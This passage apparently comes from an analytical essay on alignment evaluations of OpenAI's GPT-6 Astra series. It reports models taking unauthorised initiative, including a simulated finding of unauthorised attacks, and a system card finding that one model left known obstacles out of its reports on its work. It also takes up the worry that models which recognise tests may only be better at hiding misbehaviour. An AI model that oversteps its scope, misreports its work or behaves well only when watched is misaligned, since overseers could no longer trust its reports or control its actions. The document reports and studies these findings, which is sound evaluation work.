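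Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and getting it to push through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Discouraging idleness like Ann's may therefore have made the model more likely to take initiative as Boardman did.

OpenAI reports that ability rose with both new models, while conduct improved with GPT-6 Astra and worsened with GPT-6.1 Astra. This would be surprising if both scores reflected a single property. It does not refute the degree view, because theft and absenteeism can also rise and fall separately within a company, and Easterbrook and Fischel would still count both as agency costs. The ranking on conduct also depends on the test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more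 likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, the reverse of OpenAI's result, so staying within scope may not be a single property either.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the model's capabilities and on "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's findings that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests.

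A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than it does elsewhere, so its conduct score may partly reflect its ability to spot them. METR raised a related worry in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if later models misbehaved much less, METR would wonder whether they had become better behaved or only better at hiding misbehaviour. It thinks an ordinary pre-release test cannot answer that question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
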